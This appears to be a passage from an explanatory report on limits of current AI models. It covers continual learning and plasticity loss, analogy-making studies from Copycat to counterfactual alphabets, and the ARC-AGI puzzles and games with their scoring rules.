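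All the models eventually got worse at learning Vietnamese. The two smallest began to decline after the first cycle, and the 83-million-parameter model after the seventh. The researchers fitted this formula to the point at which the decline began:

*T* = 0.000013 × *P*^0.8269

*T* is the number of 5-billion-token tasks and *P* is the number of parameters. Doubling a model's size therefore delays the problem by a factor of about 1.8. A model with a billion parameters would start to decline after about 1.8 trillion tokens. This fits earlier work by Springer and colleagues, who found that models of roughly this size became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of pretraining.

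These results make it doubtful that enlarging the network is enough to prevent plasticity loss, but they don't show that plasticity loss limits today's leading models. The effect was small enough that differences between the training languages often hid it. Extending the formula to 100 billion parameters gives about 81 trillion tokens, but such a model would be more than 300 times larger than any in the study. The cause is also less clear than it seemed in 2024. In one mid-sized model, more than 95% of the units in a single layer went dormant, yet the 12-million-parameter model, which lost the most plasticity, kept getting worse without any further rise in dormant units.

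### What deployed systems do instead

Companies mostly avoid both failures by leaving the weights unchanged and storing new information elsewhere. The simplest place is the context window. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could hold about 2 million tokens, or roughly 25 novels, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. A model can use the exact wording of text in the window and also learn a user's taste from it. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) describes writing essays with a model whose suggestions were bad for the first four paragraphs and became good once it had seen his corrections. It lost that understanding when the session ended. Even if the session never ended, an assistant that took in 100,000 tokens every working day would fill a 2-million-token window in four weeks. Models also fail to use some of the information in their windows. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction*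 (2026) attributes this to how models process the information, since the evidence they need is already in the window.

Written notes last longer and can preserve a decision or a deadline for months. When a session gets too long, Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code writes a summary and continues from that, but anything the model leaves out is lost. Patel found that Claude Code would often undo an improvement they had worked out together because the summary didn't include the reason for it.

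Retrieval keeps documents or old conversations in a database and copies relevant passages into the context window. The database can hold years of material, so retrieval is good for facts such as a client's address. It is less useful for knowledge that is hard to search for, such as how that client prefers to hear bad news. Discussing tests of AI memory, a speaker at the AI Engineer conference (2026) said that a model can recall a fact without learning anything that will improve its later work.

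Periodic retraining can improve skills as well as add facts. To limit forgetting, developers mix old material with the new, or they freeze the original weights and train a small set of extra ones. One such set, called an adapter, takes up no more memory than a short phone video, but Transformer reports that adapters can't handle large changes in skill. The company behind the code editor Cursor updates some of its models with data from many users at once. That can make the product better for everyone, but it is a poor way to teach a model what one user wants. The model also keeps making the same mistakes until the next update.

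An assistant that combines all four can remember a great deal over several weeks. It is most likely to lose the kind of skill that an employee gains through practice and can't easily write down.

### Changing the weights during use

Researchers have recently found better ways to update a language model's weights while it reads, a technique called test-time training. In the method of Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, the model can look back directly at only the last 8,000 tokens. It has to store anything older in its weights. After every 1,000 tokens or so, it checks how well it predicted them and takes a step of gradient descent:

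*Wᵢ* = *Wᵢ₋₁* − *η* × (average gradient of the prediction loss over the latest batch)

*W* stands for the weights that can change and *η* for the step size. Only some layers in the last quarter of the network change, and each is paired with a frozen layer that protects knowledge from pretraining.

Doing this to an ordinary model works badly. In a small demonstration, it was only slightly better than having no memory of earlier tokens. Tandon and colleagues therefore change the original training too. They let the model update itself on each training text and measure its loss with those updates in place. They then adjust the starting weights to reduce that loss, which gives the model a starting point from which it can learn well.

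With 3 billion parameters, the resulting model gained as much from longer texts, up to 128,000 tokens, as a standard model that looks back at everything. At that length it was also 2.7 times faster, but it was very poor at remembering exact details. It found a pass-key hidden in a text of 128,000 tokens 6% of the time, against 99% for the standard model. It had compressed the text into a form useful for predicting what came next, and lost the key in doing so. People also remember the gist of a book better than its wording, but an assistant that handles contracts needs both. The experiments covered learning within one long text, so they don't show whether a model could accumulate skills over months.

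The computation required is another obstacle. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) calculates that updating all of a model's weights once on a 100,000-token text takes about as much computation as generating 120,000 tokens. The paper's alternative takes less computation because it changes only the part of the attention mechanism that determines what the model looks for, so the model doesn't have to process the whole text again after each update.

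Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google take a different approach in *Nested Learning* (2025). Their network, Hope, has parts that update at different speeds. Fast parts adapt to the immediate context, while slower ones hold more stable patterns. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* reports that Hope beat a standard transformer at predicting text and answering common-sense questions. But the versions tested had only 760 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and the tests did not cover learning new skills in realistic settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication *Transformer* that the method probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less", and Behrouz also doubted that it was enough.

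Even a method that worked well might take time to reach products. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* lists what companies would need to sort out first, including privacy, deliberate data poisoning, and how to undo bad updates. Safety testing is a particular problem because, as Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* explains, a model that keeps learning can drift away from the version that developers tested. The fact that a product lacks continual learning is therefore weak evidence that continual learning is technically impossible.

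### Does general intelligence need it?

In June 2025, Patel made the best-known case that language models are limited by their inability to learn on the job. He compared using a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next one written instructions. No set of instructions would let a beginner play Charlie Parker. Patel's video editors became valuable by noticing many small things over months, and he could find no way to give a model the same experience. He gave a 50% chance that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person in any white-collar work.

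Laboratories were paying for training exercises in web browsing and spreadsheets. That December, Patel argued that this effort is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not close if they won't (reproduced in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*). The first claim seems too strong, because a company might reasonably pay for training that is useful for two years, and a model with many skills has less left to learn.

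Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to the June essay that the gap is a matter of degree. Greenblatt thinks people learn at work mainly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, which is much like reinforcement learning. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but they are improving at both. Greenblatt also suspects that some ordinary fine-tuning would solve Patel's podcast problems, and that nobody has yet turned it into an easy product. A co-writer of the *AI 2027* scenario suggested that weekly and then daily fine-tuning could gradually become continual learning, and put even odds on success by the end of 2028.

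Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, doubts that AI needs to learn on the job as people do. In an interview with Patel in February 2026, he argued that broad training plus learning within the context window "may just be enough". He pointed to programming, where AI agents keep improving without learning on the job. Patel objected that programming is unusual because the code acts as an external memory that other work lacks. Amodei answered that a new programmer might need six months to understand a large body of code, whereas a model can read it straight into its context. That answer works for code, but not for jobs where much of what a worker needs to know was never written down. In remarks quoted by Khoja and Hiscott, Amodei has also suggested training models specifically to learn from their context, and even updating their weights as they do so, which would bring his position close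 to Patel's.

Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed disagree with Amodei more deeply. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they set out the "big world hypothesis" that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, partly because it contains many other agents. Any model of the world must be a rough approximation, so an agent has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in. A robot's designers can't know in advance how its motors will wear, and no training set can show what a particular investor is thinking today. Javed also points to people who lose their sense of where their limbs are and learn to walk again over two or three years by watching their feet.

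The hypothesis is a good argument for continual learning, but not necessarily for changing the weights. An agent could adapt to a worn motor by keeping recent readings in its context. The disagreement is about how far such adaptation can go. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that learning in context probably recombines concepts a model already has, whereas changing the weights could create new ones. If so, Amodei's approach should work for learning a new employer's filing system but may fail for a science that requires new concepts. Nobody has established where the limit lies, and testing it is difficult because leading models have trained on so much data that few tasks are new to them.

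Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". He would have the network learn a separate step size for each weight from experience and continually create new units. In the earlier two-weight example, a tiny step size for *w* and a normal one for *v* would solve both tasks. Javed says developers would have to train a new model this way from the start, because the model also has to learn how to learn. Sutton hopes to have it working within a couple of years. He and Javed have long experience of the problem, but they also have a commercial interest in the claim because they founded a company, Oak Lab, to build such systems.

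*Nested Learning* instead treats forgetting as a natural result of compression, since a network with limited capacity has to lose some old information to store new information. The big world hypothesis seems to imply this too, because an agent much smaller than its world can't remember all of it. A cure could still stop a network from needlessly losing important skills, as the network in the two-weight example did, but it couldn't remove the need to forget.

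### The forecasts for 2026

In his February interview with Patel, Amodei saw a "good chance" of solving continual learning within a year or two, or by early 2028 at the latest. He also guessed that a "country of geniuses in a data center" would exist in 2026 or perhaps 2027, and said he could be wrong by a year or two. He means AI systems that match Nobel Prize winners intellectually and can do any digital work through a computer's ordinary interfaces. In October, Hassabis still put AGI two to three years away, so the heads of the leading laboratories did not agree that such systems had arrived.

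Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, made a more specific prediction. According to Transformer, he said continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. The public evidence suggests that it was not. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* reported that year that no frontier model could learn by updating its weights while in use. When Javed's interviewers looked for exceptions, they named Cursor's models, which learn from large batches of users' data. However, a laboratory may have an unreleased method, and the forecast would look more accurate if long contexts and good notes counted as a satisfying solution.

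Patel predicted in December 2025 that laboratories would probably release something they called continual learning in 2026, and that reaching the human level might take another five to ten years. Cursor's updates loosely fit the first prediction. Amodei gave a much shorter estimate for video editing, the job Patel cares about most. He put roughly even odds on AI matching, within one to three years, an editor with six months' experience, whether or not the AI's weights change. One test would be to give an AI and a newly hired editor the same six months of feedback and compare their work.

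## Letter-string analogies and the use of context

If *abc* becomes *abd*, what does *iijjkk* become? One way to describe the change is "replace the last letter with the next letter of the alphabet". Someone who sees *iijjkk* as six letters will change the final *k* and answer *iijjkl*, while someone who sees three pairs will change the last pair and answer *iijjll*. Most people choose *iijjll*, according to Melanie Mitchell's *Analogy-Making as a Complex Adaptive System* (2001). Both answers follow from the example, but they differ in whether "letter" should still mean a single letter when the rule is applied to a string of pairs.

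With *xyz* the obvious rule fails, because nothing comes after *z*. Most people treat the alphabet as a circle and answer *xya*. If the puzzle rules that out, *xyd* is possible but crude. A cleverer answer treats *abc*, at the beginning of the alphabet, and *xyz*, at the end, as mirror images. The *a* then corresponds to the *z*, and the *c* to the *x*. Instead of replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet, the rule now replaces the first letter with the previous one, which gives *wyz*.

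The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter invented letter-string analogies to study how people choose an abstraction that suits the context. This ability is one of those most often named as a bottleneck. In the puzzles, "next letter" represents any relation between two things, such as "neighbour of" or "employed by".

### How Copycat chooses

*The Copycat Project* (1994) describes Copycat, a program Hofstadter and Mitchell built to model this kind of choice. The program has a workspace, a network of concepts, many tiny processes and a "temperature".

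The workspace holds the letters of the problem and the structures the program builds on them. A structure might be a link recording that *b* follows *a*, a group of the two *i*s, or a correspondence between the *c* in *abc* and the pair *kk*.

The network contains about 60 concepts, including the letters, *successor*, *predecessor*, *leftmost*, *group* and *opposite*. A concept becomes active when the program finds an example of it. It then passes some of that activity to its neighbours, and fades if nothing reinforces it. The distance between two concepts determines how easily one can replace the other, and this distance changes during a run. For instance, *successor* and *predecessor* have a link labelled *opposite*. When *opposite* becomes active, the two move closer together, and the program is more likely to swap them. Swapping them would make little sense for *ijk*, but for *xyz* it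 leads to *wyz*.

The tiny processes are called codelets. One might detect that two neighbouring letters are the same, another might propose grouping them, and a third might test the proposal or break up a competing group. The program picks the next codelet at random, but more urgent ones are more likely to be picked. If it always ran the most urgent codelet, it would never try the less promising ideas, one of which might be right.

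Temperature measures how little order the program has found so far, and it controls how random its choices are. Suppose one object in the workspace is twice as noticeable as another. At a medium temperature, a codelet is twice as likely to work on the more noticeable one. At a very high temperature the odds are almost even, and at a low temperature they are much higher than two to one. A simple formula with this behaviour sets the odds at 2^*k* to one, where *k* falls as the temperature rises. The odds are even at *k* = 0, two to one at *k* = 1 and eight to one at *k* = 3.

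Mitchell traces one run on a harder puzzle, in which *abc* becomes *abd* and the program must change *mrrjjj*. The temperature starts at 100. After 30 codelets the program has linked two of the *j*s, and the temperature is 94. After 96 codelets it has detected that *abc* runs in alphabetical order, and the temperature is 76. It then groups the *j*s and finds the usual rule, which lowers the temperature to 53. By chance, a worse rule ("replace the last letter with *d*") displaces the good one for a while, and the temperature rises to 58. The program then finds that the groups in *mrrjjj* have lengths of 1, 2 and 3, a sequence like *abc*. The temperature falls to 11, and it answers *mrrjjjj*, making the last group one letter longer.

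Over 1,000 runs, Copycat gave the more obvious answer, *mrrkkk*, 705 times and *mrrjjjj* only 42 times. But its average final temperature was lower for *mrrjjjj* (21) than for *mrrkkk* (43), which means it had found more order when it gave the rarer answer.

Copycat can change how it describes a problem without being told which description fits. But Hofstadter and Mitchell supplied all its concepts and decided which ones counted as deep, and the program can't add new ones. They designed the mechanisms to be general, but in 2001 Mitchell acknowledged that nobody had yet shown the mechanisms would work with a much larger set of concepts. Copycat's concepts are the kind of hand-built knowledge that Sutton expects general methods to overtake.

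### Relevance, contexts and pronouns

Copycat was a response to a difficulty that logicians had already met, the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. A robot that reasons by logic needs rules for what painting a door changes and also for what it leaves the same, such as the position of the table. With 20 actions and 100 facts, a programmer might have to write nearly 2,000 rules about things that stay the same. Logicians later found compact ways to state such rules. Philosophers use the same name for the broader problem of how a reasoner can find the few beliefs that matter without checking all of them.

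Mitchell gives the example of a car that makes a clacking noise and then won't start. The driver should think of a broken timing belt long before suspecting that a neighbour cut it, but shouldn't rule the neighbour out. Every possibility has to be available, but some more readily than others. Copycat's weighted random choices are one way to do this, but Copycat has only 60 concepts, so it is a small test of the method.

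McCarthy proposed making context a formal object. In his notation, ist(*c*, *p*) means that statement *p* is true in context *c*. For example, "Holmes is a detective" is true in the context of the Sherlock Holmes stories. Further rules govern which statements can move from one context to another. For the letter puzzle, a programmer could define one context in which the last item of *iijjkk* is *k* and another in which it is *kk*. Logic would then give *iijjkl* in the first and *iijjll* in the second. Someone would still have to write rules for choosing between the two answers, which is the hard part.

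In 2011 Hector Levesque proposed testing such choices with Winograd schemas, named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd. An example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." Here "it" refers to the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. Grammar doesn't help, so the reader has to know something about objects and containers. In a 2016 contest the best program got 58% right, not much better than guessing.

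Within a few years, language models came close to human performance on the test. Researchers replaced the pronoun with each candidate in turn and used the model to calculate which sentence was more probable. This method scored about 64% in 2018. In 2019 a larger model, with extra training on thousands of similar sentences, reached about 90% without being given a formal theory of context.

Some schemas were easier than Levesque intended because one candidate was more closely associated with the other words in the sentence. WinoGrande, a larger set from the group that reported the 2019 result, leaves out many such cases. The best model at the time scored 79% on it, and people scored 94%. In 2023 OpenAI reported 87.5% for GPT-4. More text, larger networks and further training were enough to close most of the gap, without the special component for common sense that resolving pronouns had seemed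 to need.

### Language models and invented alphabets

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) made letter strings a test of language models in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-3 and 57 undergraduates puzzles with six kinds of change, such as replacing a letter or sorting a jumbled sequence. Many also had a twist, such as doubled letters or a reversed target. GPT-3 was more accurate than the students on average. Both did worse as the number of twists increased, and they tended to do badly on the same kinds of puzzle. GPT-3 also did well at applying changes from letter strings to words, such as changing *cold cool warm* to *cold cool hot*.

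But GPT-3's training text contained the alphabet many times. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to separate general skill from familiarity: change an arbitrary assumption of a task but keep the reasoning the same. A system with a general procedure should do about as well as before. *Response* (Damian Hodel and Jevin West, 2023) took a similar approach to letter strings, using a shuffled alphabet and steps of two letters instead of one. GPT-3 did much worse than people on these problems.

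Martha Lewis and Mitchell tested this more systematically, first with 136 people in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning* (2024) and then with 263 in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols, and printed the new alphabet beside each problem. Across all the alphabets, people solved an average of 75% of the puzzles without a twist, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. Human accuracy hardly changed across alphabets, while the models' fell, most sharply with symbols. The gap was much smaller on harder puzzles. With one twist, people averaged 36% and GPT-3 33%, though GPT-3 did not take the symbol version.

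Webb and colleagues replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2025) that the altered puzzles require a solver to find each letter's position in an unfamiliar list, and that language models are bad at counting. On a shuffled alphabet, GPT-4 alone scored 21.7%, while a version that could write and run code did about as well as people. When told not to use code, that version scored 22.5%, so the improvement came from the code. Letting GPT-4 reason in words before answering also helped, but much less.

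In one problem from their 2024 preprint, *qahv* becomes *qahm* in the shuffled alphabet, and the model has to change *kwbf* the same way. GPT-4 wrote code that converted the example's letters to their positions in that alphabet, 12, 13, 14, 15 and 12, 13, 14, 17. It concluded that the last letter moves forward two places, and correctly answered *kwbt*. Even with code, GPT-4 made 50 errors on 120 problems, according to the preprint. In 23 of those errors, it had followed a different rule that also fitted the example.

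Lewis and Mitchell disagreed. They argued that solving the puzzles requires knowing what "next" means in the new alphabet, not that *b* is its sixth letter. GPT-4 seemed to know this, since it could name the next letter every time and the previous one at least 97% of the time. They also pointed out that Hofstadter and Mitchell had deliberately kept arithmetic out of these puzzles, so a solver was never supposed to need to know that *t* comes eleven letters after *i*.

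The two sides had tested different skills. Lewis and Mitchell gave GPT-4 a letter and asked for its neighbour. Webb and colleagues gave it two letters and asked how far apart they were, and for distances of up to two places it was right only 10.8% of the time. An analogy needs both skills, because the solver has to work out the relation in the example before applying it to a new string. GPT-4 could apply "next letter" but often couldn't recognise such a step between two given letters. Recognising the relation is a large part of seeing the analogy, even if this failure can also be called weak counting.

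Lewis and Mitchell also found failures that poor counting doesn't explain. In one test, the solver fills a blank in a grid of digits, normally at the bottom right. When they moved the blank elsewhere, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people's rose slightly, from 72% to 77%. GPT-4 could say where the blank was, and swapping the digits for symbols barely affected its accuracy. A model that writes from left to right may be better at continuing a pattern than at filling a gap in the middle. On 18 story analogies, GPT-4 chose correctly every time when the right answer came first but only 13 times when it came second, while the order made no difference to people.

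### Children and symbols

Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues, including Mitchell, compared models with children as well as adults in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024). They gave five short puzzles in each of three alphabets to 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four models. One alphabet was made of symbols, beginning \* @ % !, and appeared with every puzzle.

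| Group | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

Every model matched, beat or came close to the children in the Latin alphabet, but did much worse than them with symbols. Separate tests of each rule help to explain why. The models could easily repeat a symbol, which doesn't depend on the order of the alphabet, but they struggled to move backwards or two places forward. However, Claude 3.5 was equally good at naming neighbours in all three alphabets and its analogies still got worse with symbols, so its problem can't have been finding the next symbol.

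Some of the errors look more like a poor choice of abstraction. If *de* becomes *dff*, then *gh* should become *gii*, but a solver that takes the change literally copies the *f*s and writes *gff*. People in the study never made this kind of error. It accounted for 5% to 21% of the models' answers, and for more than a third of GPT-4o's mistakes.

The comparison disadvantaged the models in one respect, because they had to answer without writing out any working. Stevenson and colleagues limited each reply to ten tokens, and Lewis and Mitchell asked for immediate answers because they were testing a claim about immediate answers. Neither study included models trained to reason at length, so the results describe what models could do in 2023 and 2024 without step-by-step reasoning.

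### Newer models and irrelevant information

Reasoning models do well on more conventional analogy questions. In *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), they scored between 83% and 91% on analogies and between 73% and 78% on deduction. But the argument over GPT-3 also began with high scores on ordinary questions, and such scores don't measure how well a model would handle an invented alphabet.

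Small models have trouble going backwards even in the normal alphabet. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested two of them on three-letter strings. After two worked examples, both had largely mastered replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. When the task was to replace the first letter with the previous one, a Gemma model got that letter right only 23.6% of the time, but it always copied the unchanged final letter correctly. It could apparently identify which part of the string to keep but couldn't take the backward step. Stepping backwards is probably a weak auxiliary skill, since the alphabet appears in text forwards far more often than backwards.

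Another way to test the use of context is to add a detail that doesn't matter. Suppose a baker makes 40 rolls, five of them slightly smaller than the rest, and sells 25. A model asked how many are left should ignore the size of the rolls, but it may subtract the five just because the number is there. In *BanglaMATH* (2025), two irrelevant details lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 by about 20% on school problems in Bangla. In *DAGGER* (2026), which also used Bangla, one small model's accuracy fell from 53.7% to 13.0%. Reasoning models did better, but they still lost 14 to 20 points and used about five times as many tokens. Quantities belonging to some other person or thing in the story lowered accuracy the most. Models have seen much less Bangla than English, so part of the loss may come from trouble with the language.

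Longer reasoning can make a distraction worse. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) found that models trained to reason about images generally mentioned irrelevant objects more often than the models they were built from, especially when they went on to answer wrongly. They often then treated those objects as evidence. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) examined the internal attention of a small reasoning model and found that much more of it went to irrelevant text when the model got a problem wrong. This attention may have caused the errors, or the model may have searched more widely because it was already failing to solve the problem.

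These experiments don't cover the strongest models of late 2026. These models routinely run code, so they can probably find a letter's place in a shuffled alphabet. They may not always pick the right description of a problem, though, since models have mistaken new games for familiar ones in the ARC-AGI tests.

### What a failure on a reworded problem means

A lower score on a changed problem is ambiguous, because the change may have made the problem harder in some other way. The survey *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) attributes the altered-alphabet results to trouble with retrieval, abstraction and re-representation (recasting a problem in a more useful form). Webb and colleagues would attribute most of them to trouble with counting, and accuracy alone can't show which explanation is right.

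Better controls can separate a failure to judge relevance from other effects of adding text. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) compared three additions to the same arithmetic problems. An irrelevant clause that seemed to belong to the story lowered scores by roughly ten points when the models wrote out their reasoning. Filler of the same length, containing the same number, lowered them by about five. Filler with no number had no measurable effect, so the extra length was harmless. About half the damage therefore came from the extra number, and the rest came from how the models interpreted the clause, which is much closer to a failure to judge what is relevant.

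The same reasoning applies to the code experiment. If a calculator or a few lines of code restore a model's performance, the model probably had the abstraction and lacked the means to use it. But in one set of ten problems in the preprint by Webb and colleagues, GPT-4 had to extend a sequence by a step of two letters, and it got nine wrong. In those nine, it could have run code to measure the step, but it used a step of one without measuring. On the tenth, it ran the code and answered correctly.

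## The ARC-AGI puzzles and games

Giving a model an altered alphabet is an awkward way to test reasoning on new material, because the model has seen the normal alphabet many times. In 2019 François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, published a set of puzzles that avoid this difficulty by using coloured squares instead of letters and giving each puzzle its own rule. The set became ARC-AGI-1, the first of three tests now run by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded.

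The puzzles grew out of a definition of intelligence, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI* gives as "skill-acquisition efficiency on unknown tasks". Skill alone says little, because developers can obtain it by building in knowledge or providing enough practice, as they did with chess. Leaving out some weighting terms, Chollet's measure is roughly the average over many tasks of:

*G* / (*P* + *E*)

*G* is how far the task goes beyond anything the learner has met, *P* is the relevant knowledge it starts with, and *E* is the experience it needs to reach a given standard. Suppose two learners start with *P* = 2 and master a game with *G* = 10. One needs 3 units of experience and scores 10/(2 + 3) = 2, while the other needs 98 and scores 10/(2 + 98) = 0.1. Chollet defined these quantities using the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. No general method can calculate that length,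 so the tests only approximate the measure. The tests keep *P* small by relying on "core knowledge", such as the ideas that objects persist, that shapes can be symmetrical and that some things pursue goals.

### Puzzles on a grid

An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle usually has between two and six pairs of grids, each showing a picture before and after some change. The solver works out the change and applies it to a new grid, and a single wrong cell makes the answer wrong. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell is one of ten colours. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) lists typical rules, such as completing a pattern, moving objects as if they were falling, or removing everything except the largest shape. If the blocks in every example drop to the bottom, the solver has to drop the blocks in the new grid too.

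ARC-AGI-2 has the same format, but its puzzles need several steps of reasoning. People take about 300 seconds on average to solve one, compared with 30 seconds in ARC-AGI-1. When the test came out, ARC Prize (2025) reported that at least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts. Plain language models scored 0%, and the reasoning models then available scored below 10%.

Both sets are now nearly solved. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Larger networks alone were not enough. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that in March 2026 even the latest language models did badly on ARC-AGI-1 if they could not reason before answering. The puzzles therefore exposed a bottleneck in pretraining, which reasoning models overcame within a couple of years.

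### Specialised solvers

Contest entrants have often used test-time training, which adjusts a network's weights separately for each puzzle. Three example pairs are too few to train on directly, so the system makes exercises from them. It can hide each pair's output in turn and use the other two pairs as examples, which gives three exercises. Rotating and reflecting the grids gives eight versions of each exercise, or 24 in all. Ten colourings of each bring the total to 240. The network trains briefly on these before it attempts the real question. In 2024 this technique reached 53.5% on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The 2025 winner, a team from NVIDIA called NVARC, combined it with artificially generated practice puzzles and got 24% on ARC-AGI-2.

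The 2026 contest results came out on December 4. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won on ARC-AGI-2 with 91.25%, and that three other teams passed 85%. Chen's system ran on open-source AI without internet access, according to the press release *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*.

Much smaller networks can also solve many of the puzzles. Cognizant trained one with 75 million parameters only on ARC data, and it solved about 76% of a public set from ARC-AGI-1. Training and testing took a little over four hours in total on one chip. This network is clearly narrow AI, since it can't do anything else. It scored only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2, so the harder set is better at revealing when a system is specialized. But a high score on either set is evidence of general intelligence only if the system wasn't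 built for the puzzles.

Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, removed the neural network altogether. Their solver, AlexNot, searches for a short program that reproduces the example pairs. A program that lists the colour of all 900 cells in a large grid would fit its example perfectly but be useless on a new grid, whereas "flip the grid left to right" is much shorter and would still work. AlexNot therefore favours programs that are short and accurate. Pattern detectors based on core knowledge guide its evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies the more promising candidates.

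AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using 30 seconds of processor time and $0.000035 for each. Combined with NVARC's neural solver, it scored 31.53% in the 2026 contest. NVARC had scored 24% a year earlier, so the two methods probably solve somewhat different puzzles, though the scores come from different years. Case and Danger see the result as small-scale evidence for the neurosymbolic argument that a combination beats either part alone, and they don't recommend a return to purely symbolic AI. Other systems scored over 90% later that year, so 31.53% was far from the limit, but those scores don't show whether the systems also needed a symbolic part.

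### Right answers from the wrong rule

A correct grid does not prove that a model found the rule the designer intended. ConceptARC, a simpler set of puzzles from Melanie Mitchell's research group, makes it easier to check whether a model did, because it sorts puzzles by concept, such as "inside" or "same and different". In 2025 Claas Beger, Mitchell and colleagues asked models to give both an answer and an explanation of their rule.

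When given the grids as text, some of the models were as accurate as people, but their rules relied on superficial features far more often than people's did. When given the grids as images, the models were much less accurate, but many of their rules were the intended ones, applied badly. Accuracy therefore overstated the models' ability with text and understated it with images. One limitation of the study is that the rule a model states may not be the one it used.

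### Games without instructions

In ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, the player gets no examples and has to discover both the rules and the goal. Each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nothing happens between moves, so quick reactions don't help. The prompt for a model begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", and the rest only explains how to reply.

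In the game code-named cd82, one key turns a container and another dips it in paint. The player has to use them to recreate a pattern shown in the top left corner, but nothing identifies the pattern as the target. A player who presses a key and sees the container turn has learned a rule, but still doesn't know how turning it helps to win the game.

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper divides the task into four abilities: exploring, building a model of how the game works, finding a goal, and planning how to reach it. The opening level is easy enough that random moves sometimes win it, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones. Of the 135 games, 25 are public, and the other 110 are harder and deliberately unlike them. The designers also checked that the games differed. If one program could solve two games and was less than half as long as two separate programs, the games were probably too similar.

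### How the score works

The score depends on how many actions a model needs, not how long it thinks. For each level it is:

*S* = min(1.15, *h*/*a*)²

Here *h* is the human baseline and *a* is the number of actions the model took. If *h* is 10, a model that takes 20 actions scores (10/20)² = 25%, and one that takes 100 scores (10/100)² = 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. As written, the formula allows up to 132% for a level finished in very few actions, because it squares the 1.15, but the accompanying text gives the maximum as 115%.

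Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score, the second 2/15, and so on up to 5/15. The score for a game can't exceed the combined weight of the levels the model finished, so a model that finishes only the first three gets at most 6/15, or 40%, however few actions it takes. That is more than the 25% it would get for finishing all five with twice as many actions as the baseline. The paper uses five levels in its scoring formula but elsewhere requires at least six per game. With six, the same rule would give weights from 1/21 to 6/21.

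The overall score is the average across all games. A model can get a perfect score without matching people on every level, because levels it finishes unusually fast can make up for slower ones in the same game.

To set the baseline, the Foundation had ten members of the public try each game for the first time. For each level, it ranked the people who finished by how few actions they took, then used the upper median. When only four or five of the ten finish, the baseline is the third-best result among everyone who tried, which is a higher standard than a typical person's performance. The claim that people can solve every game means that at least two of the ten testers completed each one.

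Official runs stop when a model has used five times the human number of actions on a level. It could then score at most 4% on that level, and the paper calls the cutoff's effect on scores negligible. But the cutoff also keeps the model from reaching later levels, which are worth more, so a model that learned slowly at first and then played well would lose more than 4%.

### Why early models failed

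At launch, the four leading models tested scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. To find out why such models did so badly, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays of two later models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. It found that they usually noticed what an action did but failed to turn it into a useful rule. In the game cd82, Opus worked out by its fourth move that one key turned the container, and saw by its sixth that another applied paint. But it never combined the two into a plan to turn the container and then dip it to copy the pattern.

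The models also mistook the games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combinations of keys as Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball off a bat. It based a theory of the whole game on one resemblance on the screen, then used its moves to test that theory.

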